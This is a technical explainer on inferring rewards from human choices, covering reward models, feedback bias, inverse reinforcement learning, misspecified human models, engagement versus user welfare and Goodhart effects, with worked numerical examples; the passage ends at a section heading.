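Suppose a news app repeatedly offers a user a short clip and a long article, and the user picks the clip 80% of the time. If d is the clip's score minus the article's, the average loss is

−0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln(1 − σ(d)).

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.8, which gives

d = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The reward model therefore scores the clip 1.39 higher than the article. Now suppose that on reflection, say while planning the week's reading on a Sunday, the same user would pick the clip only 30% of the time. The same steps give

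d = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85,

so the article comes out ahead. An app that trains on the first reward will learn to show the clip, and one that trains on the second will learn to show the article.

The formula converts a frequency into a gap between scores. The arithmetic is equally valid in both cases, and the developers decide which frequency to use. Training on the everyday choices will not move the scores towards the reflective answer, because a gap of −0.85 has an average loss of 1.03 on those choices, compared with 0.69 for scoring the two equally and 0.50 for the best fit. Collecting more everyday choices only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise.

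### Fitting a classifier to reactions

Most products show users one response at a time, rather than two side by side, and record whether the user reacts. Developers therefore train a classifier to predict the probability p of a reaction. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the user reacted and −ln(1 − p) if not.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe such a classifier at Meta, which predicts whether a user will put a heart on a chatbot's message, given up to ten turns of the conversation. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

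About 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a classifier that never predicted one would be right 99.9% of the time. The team therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111, so the classifier's scores no longer give the probability of a heart in normal use. A well-fitted classifier would give a message with a true 1% chance of a heart a score of about 53%, though the order of the messages would stay the same.

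The classifier predicted hearts very well. The team averaged its scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, and the averages had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts in live tests. But it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

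Production data can mislead a classifier in other ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots in a live product, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. Classifiers trained on these reactions favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The share of positive reactions also varied greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the response.

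### Missing and self-selected reactions

Wang and colleagues offer a way to allow for users who liked a response but did not react to it. Their method uses one model for p, the probability that the user likes the response, and another for t, the probability that the user is inclined to react. If a response got no reaction, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

In the earlier example of copied responses, where 80% of users liked each kind, the formula implies that users liked 67% of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied conversational replies. The method counts each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked in these proportions, then retrains both models and repeats the process.

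Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated responses by hiding the ratings and simulating reactions. Their method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a classifier that counted silence as dislike. They prove that the method's training objective is unbiased if its estimates of who stayed silent and why are correct. But copy rates can't confirm those estimates, because p = 0.8 and t = 0.5 give the same 40% copy rate as p = 0.5 and t = 0.8.

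Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record both liking and disliking, but only from users who choose to press them. Suppose 62% of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, and 5% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied ones press a button. The log will contain 31 thumbs-up and 95 thumbs-down, so the product will seem to satisfy only 25% of its users. The log would be the same if 31% of users were satisfied and 10% of them pressed a button, along with about 14% of dissatisfied users. Developers therefore can't work out the satisfaction rate for each topic from these counts alone, because they don't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users press a button.

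Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. By those scores, 62% of the responses were good. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to react when dissatisfied, and only 26% of their reactions were positive. Reweighting the reactions by topic raised the estimate to between 36% and 38%. A model with one response rate for all satisfied users and another for all dissatisfied ones overshot to 85%. The best estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72%. It came from a model that started with rough outside knowledge that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. More elaborate statistics did not make up for not knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied users react, which developers could estimate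 by asking a random sample of users what they thought.

### Noisy choice and its inversion

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a more general account of choice, the Boltzmann model. It gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C as

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how consistently the person picks what is best for them by the reward r. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

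Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives a justification for this formula. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further assumptions. This is a good reason to use the formula when we have no better information, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

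Inverse reinforcement learning uses the model in reverse, to infer the reward from the choices. In the Bayesian version, the system starts with a probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that reward. Suppose the health coach assigns a 50% probability to a walk being worth 1 more to Maria than a stretch, and 50% to it being worth 1 less. She then chooses the walk three times in a row. With β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds that she values the walk more by e (about 2.7), so the probability rises from 50% to 95%. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 57%, because an erratic person's choices are weaker evidence.

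Most behaviour is a sequence of actions, and people often do unpleasant things for the sake of later rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this by replacing r(c) with the long-run value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards. The system therefore has to know what each action leads to. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, point out that this requirement is reasonable for an expert parking a car, since engineers can record the controls and simulate the car. It is much harder to meet with web logs, where a company may have a complete record of a student reading course notes online but no record of the exam the student was reading them for.

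A common approach is to model the reward as a weighted sum of features. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the rule for adjusting the weights as the average features of the trips people made minus those of the trips the model predicts. If real travellers change trains 0.5 times per trip and the model predicts 1.2 changes, the difference is −0.7, so training lowers the weight on changes. The model then predicts trips under the new reward, and the process repeats until the averages match.

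How accurate the reward needs to be depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a developer who only wants to imitate a driver can accept any reward that helps with the imitation, but one who wants to know what the driver cares about needs the true reward.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

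People give information about what they want in many other ways, such as grabbing a robot's arm or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the Boltzmann model can cover most of these if the designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from and a grounding function. The set of options may be implicit. The grounding function translates each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it.

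| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two on show | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Everything the person could have done | The behaviours themselves |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Other instructions they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
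| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | What the robot did or what the person expected |
| Writes a reward function | Other functions they could have written | What the robot does in training under each function |

Under this approach, a thumbs-down means a response was worse than the user expected. A user with low expectations may therefore praise a response that a more demanding user would reject. A written complaint also fits the framework, but the designer has to work out which responses would have satisfied it.

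The last row gives another way to interpret the coach's original reward. The coach's developers chose to reward compliance, perhaps while picturing suggestions that a nurse might make. A system built on this framework would treat their choice as evidence that rewarding compliance leads to good behaviour in cases like those, and would remain uncertain about what they wanted in other cases.

The framework also makes it easy to combine several kinds of feedback, because the system can multiply their probabilities if each piece is independent given the reward. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback while the system knew little, and that comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thought it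 was about to do something seriously wrong.

All this depends on getting the set of options right. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it.

### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

Even with unlimited records and an exactly correct human model, developers cannot always recover the reward. Comparisons give only relative information, so adding 100 to every score in a Bradley–Terry model changes none of its predictions. The ranking itself may also have gaps. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong people's preferences are, warns that comparisons are meaningful only between items that the training data connect. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices don't determine how a poem should score relative to a program.

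The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because only the product of β and r affects behaviour. The user who picks the clip 80% of the time may have a reward gap of 1.39 and β = 1, or a gap of 0.69 and β = 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes this ambiguity by adopting the convention that the weights in the reward add up to 1. The choice of scale affects training when developers add a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

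Absolute judgements can supply some information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has an average reward and a spread, which reflects how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine these values, but the paper proves that the probabilities of a response clearing two fixed thresholds are enough to determine them if the model's assumptions hold. A developer could, for example, ask raters whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

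Inconsistent choices can be more informative than consistent ones. Someone who picks one option over another every time shows only that they prefer it, while someone who picks it 70% of the time also shows by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this holds when people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula. With many other kinds of error, the frequencies would not reveal how strong the preference is.

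Sequences of actions bring a further ambiguity. Suppose a man walks to a café in two steps, and that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Perhaps the walk is worth nothing to him and the coffee is worth 10. Or perhaps setting out is worth 9, the coffee is worth nothing, and turning back halfway costs him 10. Either way, the trip is worth 9 when he leaves home, and the gap between going on and turning back is also the same. He would behave identically under both rewards, down to the frequency of his mistakes. In general, the developers can replace r with

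r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the action, γ is the discount (0.9 here), and Φ is any function of the situation that is zero once the episode ends. In the example, Φ is 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. Researchers call this change potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour alone cannot rule it out, however rich the data.

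Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so it is harmless if the developers only want to plan the man's route. But it is a serious problem when they want to know what benefits him, because his behaviour fits both the possibility that he cares only about the coffee and the possibility that the coffee is worth nothing to him.

Behaviour can also leave it unclear which outcomes a user likes, and this ambiguity can lead a system to act badly. Suppose a user keeps trying a restaurant where half the meals are wonderful, worth 10, and half are dreadful, worth −6. The decision to go depends only on the average, which is 2, so the user would make the same decision if the wonderful meals were worth −6 and the dreadful ones 10. If a booking system then finds a way to make 90% of the meals wonderful, the true average rises to 8.4, but under the swapped reward it falls to −4.4. A system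 that had learned the swapped reward would therefore avoid the improvement. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be almost arbitrarily wrong in this way wherever the consequences of actions differ between training and use. Data from several environments would narrow the possibilities, and so would asking the user about the meal afterwards.

These results assume that developers know what people believe about the consequences of their actions. In practice, developers may have to infer these beliefs too. Maria may skip the walk because she does not care about her blood pressure or because she doubts that walking will lower it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods from economics and machine learning, warns that a model with wrong assumptions about beliefs can fit people's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong rewards.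 The model may then also mispredict what people would do in new circumstances, although some such predictions are correct even when the rewards remain uncertain.

Sometimes the remedy is to observe a different choice. Milli studies an economic model in which a person first picks a menu and later picks an item from it under temptation. An observer can't recover the person's earlier preferences from the later choices alone, but can recover them from choices between menus if the person foresees the temptation. With n items, the number of comparisons required grows roughly as n² log n. For example, the news app could ask its user on Sunday whether to include clips in the coming week's feed.

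## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

To infer what people want from what they do, developers have to assume a model of how people choose their actions, and no model they could write down is completely right. People plan badly, overlook options, give in to impulses and misunderstand how things work. Leaving one of these errors out of the model may hardly affect the inferred reward, or may reverse it.

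### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Developers would not need to assume a human model if they could learn it from behaviour, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot supply both. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy is then

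π = p(R).

An observer sees only π. Suppose Maria always does the stretch when the coach suggests it and always skips the walk. All of these explanations fit:

| What Maria wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be healthier, which favours the walk | Sensibly, except that she avoids effort |
| Nothing | She does the same things whatever her goals are |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
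| To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the worst option for her goals |
| The opposite of the first row | She works against her own goals, and also avoids effort |

Any reward can be paired with some planner that produces Maria's behaviour. Watching her in more situations would not help, because these pairs all predict the same behaviour in every situation. So whatever a system does for Maria, its loss under some reward that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

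The argument still applies if we ask Maria what she wants, because her answers are also behaviour. If she did work against her own goals, she might misreport them too.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Most of these explanations look absurd, so it is natural to prefer the simplest one that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward.

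Running the planner on the reward reproduces Maria's behaviour, so the program for an explanation cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth explanations come close to this minimum because each is a program for the behaviour plus a few extra lines, such as "the reward is 1 if Maria would take this action and 0 otherwise".

The sensible explanation in the first row probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, psychologists have found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

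"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity cannot distinguish a set of goals from its exact opposite. Given a program that explains a person's behaviour, a programmer can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner, which turns rewards into actions, reverse it back. The new program predicts the same behaviour from opposite goals and is barely longer. Counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is very short, but they would have to know that explanation first.

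### Assumptions that would settle the matter

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The researchers call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

One such assumption would be that the steps in a person's thinking reveal their goals. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, paying to compare hands. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead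 to the same action. If an observer could see that Alice had worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, the first explanation would be far more plausible. Even then, the observer has to assume that a particular process in her brain is an estimate of her chances.

Developers rely on normative assumptions whether or not they state them. The Boltzmann model, for example, assumes that people choose an option more often the better it is for them. A developer who trusts a person's choice of song more than their choice of pension plan makes another such assumption. These assumptions make inference possible, but more behavioural data cannot show that they are true.

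### How much error the standard models tolerate

If developers have to assume a model of human behaviour, they need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward fails. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for three common models. One assumes that people act optimally, and another is the Boltzmann model. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people balance reward against randomness in their actions. The table shows which errors each model tolerates, given unlimited data.

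| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policy | Errors that still rank every policy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None (it cannot recover the ranking even when it is true) |
| Boltzmann | Any error, provided the best actions are still the most likely ones | A wrong value of β, the consistency of choice |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

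The Boltzmann model can therefore be useful despite a fair amount of inaccuracy. If someone picks the best of three options 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, a system can still identify the best option, even if the percentages don't fit the formula exactly. But this fails when temptation or habit makes a worse option the most likely choice, as may have happened with Maria's stretch.

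None of the three models tolerates a mistake about what people's actions lead to, or about the discount factor. Suppose that a walk costs Maria 100 units of effort today and gives her 110 units of benefit tomorrow, and that she values tomorrow's rewards at 0.90 of today's. The walk is worth

−100 + 0.90 × 110 = −1

to her, so with β = 1 she takes it only 27% of the time. The developers know the effort but wrongly assume a discount factor of 0.92. To explain why she usually skips the walk, they have to infer a benefit of 107.6, because −100 + 0.92 × 107.6 is also about −1. If the coach then plans with a factor of 0.92, it will advise against the walk. With the true benefit of 110, the same calculation gives +1.2 and favours the walk.

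The mistake matters here because the effort and the benefit are large and nearly cancel out. If the walk took 1 unit of effort and gave 3 units of benefit, an error of 0.02 in the discount factor would not matter. Many health and study decisions are like the first case, requiring a large effort now for a large benefit later.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and is at most 1. They prove that even the tiniest error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Small errors in the observed behaviour can produce an even larger distance. Someone who chooses the walk 50.1% of the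 time slightly prefers it to the stretch, but at 49.9% the preference reverses, and after rescaling the two rewards are exact opposites.

These results show what can happen in the worst case, but not how often it happens. The distance also doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so reversing a very slight one counts as a complete reversal. If Maria is almost indifferent between two activities, it hardly matters which one the coach suggests. Developers can rule out some bad cases by considering only certain kinds of reward, but this helps only if the true reward is among them.

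### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion but starts with a negative result. It proves that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a human model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead the system to infer a badly wrong reward.

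Their proof depends on putting the error in the worst possible place. Suppose a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and a hidden number θ describes their taste. People with θ near 0 like low settings, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The only recorded choice is a setting of 1. The system assumes that people choose noisily according to their tastes, so it infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people who like low settings have a strange bias towards an extremely thin slice of the dial at 1. If the slice is thin enough, the human model is wrong by a negligible amount overall, but the recorded choice falls inside the slice, so the true θ may be close to 0.

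Real biases are unlikely to fall exactly on the actions in somebody's dataset. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases, and find one called strong log-concavity. The condition is that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become attractive again. Under this condition,

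average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the choices that the human model predicts for someone with the true θ.

With plenty of data, the system picks the θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives each choice. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c, the loss at the true θ exceeds the loss at the inferred θ by at least (c/2) times the squared error. But the loss at the true θ is only D above the lowest loss that any model could achieve, so the squared error is at most (2/c) × D.

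The same divergence allows a much larger error when c is small. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the gap between the scores of two options is never more than 1, c is about 0.20, and a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of up to 0.32. If the gap can reach 5, people may choose the better option 99.3% of the time. Then c falls to 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7. When people almost always choose the same option, a slightly wrong model can badly misjudge how much they prefer that option.

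The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up may therefore have a θ in either range, and a small error in the human model could lead the system to choose the wrong one.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether small errors in the model of the person cause large errors in practice. In three simulated mazes, a player could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated players underestimated the chance of a wrong move and headed for the goal too readily. Others cared too little about the future and stopped at the nearer point too readily. The error in the inferred value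 grew with the players' bias, but small biases did not produce large errors.

The researchers then used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-perfect pilot to create a series of human models. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred position fell.

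This is encouraging evidence, but the task was much easier than inferring someone's interests. The system had to find a single number and knew everything else about the reward. The researchers could also make their human model as accurate as they liked, because the "real" behaviour came from a policy they had trained.

Skalse and Abate criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Maria's walk shows how both sides can be right. The developers inferred a benefit of 107.6 when the truth was 110, and this error of about 2% reversed the coach's advice. With a good human model, developers can reasonably estimate how much people value something, but developers should be cautious when a decision depends on a small difference between large estimates.

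### People who know they are teaching

People sometimes change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. Someone may skip a video they would enjoy so that an app does not show them ten more like it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people literal if they simply pursue their goals, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will teach the system about those goals.

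Suppose a robot sees someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It initially puts the chance at 50%. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot therefore lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. The second estimate is badly wrong if the person was literal and just happened to take the pavement.

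Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer for a robot to assume that a person is literal (acting without trying to teach the robot) than pedagogic (acting to teach it). A robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because teaching can only improve on ordinary behaviour. With a literal person, it also does at least as well as a robot that assumes a pedagogic person, because its model is correct.

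They also used data from 60 people who moved through small grids with coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Half of the experiment's conditions asked people only to score points, and the other half told them that a learner would see their route. Even from people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the costs at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant. This was partly because people did not teach consistently. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

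The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal one, but it did not lead to better inferences about the costs. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, adapted here to a news app. Three of nine users want quick updates, and of these, two read only headlines and one skims. The other six want depth, and of these, two skim and four read in full.

| | Real behaviour and Model 1 | Model 2 |
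|---|---|---|
| Quick-update users who skim | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Depth users who skim | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Inferred chance that a skimmer wants depth | 50% | 67% |

Model 1 predicts behaviour perfectly, while Model 2 mispredicts the users who want depth. But two of the three people who skim want depth, so Model 2 gives the right answer. Its error cancels out the app's false assumption that the two kinds of user are equally common. Developers who improve only one part of a model can therefore make its inferences worse. To check whether they have, they need some users whose goals they know from another source.

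### Options the person never saw

A human model also has to specify which options people were choosing between. Suppose that three options have true rewards of A = 1, B = 0 and C = 3, but a person sees only A and B. With β = 1, the person picks A with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 73%

and B the other 27% of the time. A system that knows the real options will correctly infer that A is worth 1 more than B, and will learn nothing about C.

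Now suppose the system assumes C was visible too. If the person had seen all three, they would have picked C about 84% of the time, but because C was hidden, the system records that they never picked it. To fit this record, it has to push C's score down without limit. Even if the developers stop it once C has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked, C's score is 5.6 below B's, when it should be 3 above, so the system ranks the best option last. More data of the same kind will make it more certain of this ranking, and if it then stops recommending C, the person will have no chance to correct it.

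*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a bright packet because they did not notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like bright packets and high prices. Recording what was on the shelf, or on a screen, would not fully solve this, because people overlook things in plain view.

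Freedman and colleagues classify errors about a person's options by how the assumed options differ from the real ones and whether the person had access to the best option. They tested each class in four simulated grids, with 24 trials per class. In every trial, a simulated person gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot inferred a reward from it.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Typical effect on the robot |
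|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | Overconfident |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | Underconfident |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | Overconfident |
| B2 | Too many | No | Underconfident |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | No clear pattern in confidence, but the largest losses |

The example with A, B and C belongs to class B2. The simulated robots in that class tended to be underconfident because they saw only one demonstration, whereas the system in the example becomes more confident with every choice.

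In every class, the typical error was too small to change what the robot did. The average loss was far higher in some classes than in others, and the worst losses in B3 were about ten times as large as those in A3 or B2. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice was the worst one for their real goals among the options the robot thought they had, so the robot learned the opposite of those goals.

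Freedman and colleagues also prove that these errors cancel out on average, giving an expected loss of zero, if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. Product developers probably cannot rely on the second condition. A company knows its whole catalogue, but each user has seen only a little of it, so the company's systems are more likely to assume too many options than too few.

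An error is easiest to notice when a person chooses something that the system's model rules out. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour. There is no such warning when the system assumes the person has more options than they do, because its model already allows every choice the person makes.

### Impulse and reflection

Even a system that has accurate information about which options people considered may misinterpret a choice made on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform whose designers want to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest finished it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

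In their model, an impulsive system and a reflective system share control of each user. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos, with these properties:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective system can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still has an interest in continuing.
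- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while that interest lasts.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still benefits from the items. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one gives a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective system has had enough but the impulsive system keeps going. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The average length of a visit and its net value to the user are therefore

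T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective system also decides whether to visit at all, and it stays away if S would be negative.

Suppose that q is 0.8, v is 3 and W is 1, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
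| 0.92 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

Visits get longer while their value falls, until the user suddenly quits. If the platform had instead raised q from 0.8 to 0.9 and kept p at 0, visits would have doubled in both length, from 5 items to 10, and value.

Visit lengths cannot show which change has taken place, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. For example, visits average 6.5 items both when q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 and when the values are swapped, but their worth to the user falls from 8.5 to 1.

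Moreishness can benefit the user. Suppose more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p. The user then does best at a p of about 0.55, where a visit is worth 11.5 instead of 10. A platform that maximises engagement raises p to about 0.94, where the visit is worth nothing.

The model counts only the reflective system's preferences as the user's real interests. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and usage data could not confirm it. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment also matters would judge the same visits less harshly.

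### When longer use is a good sign

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the highest engagement can be worse for users than the best available content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold users' interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second problem can occur even when users are not impulsive. Suppose that one set of cooking videos has q = 0.5 and v = 6, and another has q = 0.8 and v = 2. With p = 0 and W = 1, users who choose the first set watch 2 videos and gain 10, while users who choose the second watch 5 videos and gain 5. The second set gets more engagement because it takes longer to teach the same dish.

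A platform could investigate by asking users after each visit how worthwhile it was, and comparing the answers with the length of the visit. According to the model, the pattern depends on p, q and v:

| | Value v more than twice W | Value v less than twice W |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective interest lasts longer (q > p) | Longer visits are always better | Beyond some length, longer visits are better |
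| Impulse lasts longer (p > q) | Beyond some length, longer visits are worse | Longer visits are always worse |

The threshold of twice W comes from the case where p and q are equal. The user then enjoys about half of a visit of any length on average, so each extra item adds v/2 in value and subtracts W.

Maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. If p is never more than a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, then choosing the content with the highest engagement costs the user at most

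2b × (length of the best visit) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where the best visit is the one with the highest value to the user. Suppose that a is 0.05, b is 0.1, v₀ is 3, W is 1 and the best visit lasts 5 items. The user then loses at most about 1.2 from a visit worth roughly 10. If a is 0.9 instead, the limit rises to about 29, which is no protection at all. An app for checking bus times probably meets both conditions, while a feed of short videos chosen from millions probably meets neither.

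## How hard to optimise the learned reward

An imperfect reward does little harm when a system optimises it only weakly. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one in every 1,000 responses that a chatbot might give. If the chatbot generates two responses and sends the one with the higher score, an overrated response will rarely be among them. If it generates 10,000, about ten will be overrated, and one of those will probably get the highest score. The reward model is equally accurate on past data in both cases, but its mistakes are far more likely to affect which response the chatbot sends when there are more to choose from.

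### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise. The suggestions with last week's highest follow rates will include some that users just happened to have time for.
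- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The coach might go beyond anything a nurse would suggest and recommend one deep breath, which everybody will take and which does almost nothing.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Users with plenty of free time may follow more suggestions and also be healthier, but getting a busy user to follow more suggestions will not give them free time.
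- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. If an insurer offers discounts for a high follow rate, some users will tap "done" from the sofa.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure, but it is also the mildest kind. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then

expected goal = score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)).

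When true value and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Both are worth less than their scores, but the higher-scoring response is still the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to overcome, since a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

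### Rewards that leave something out

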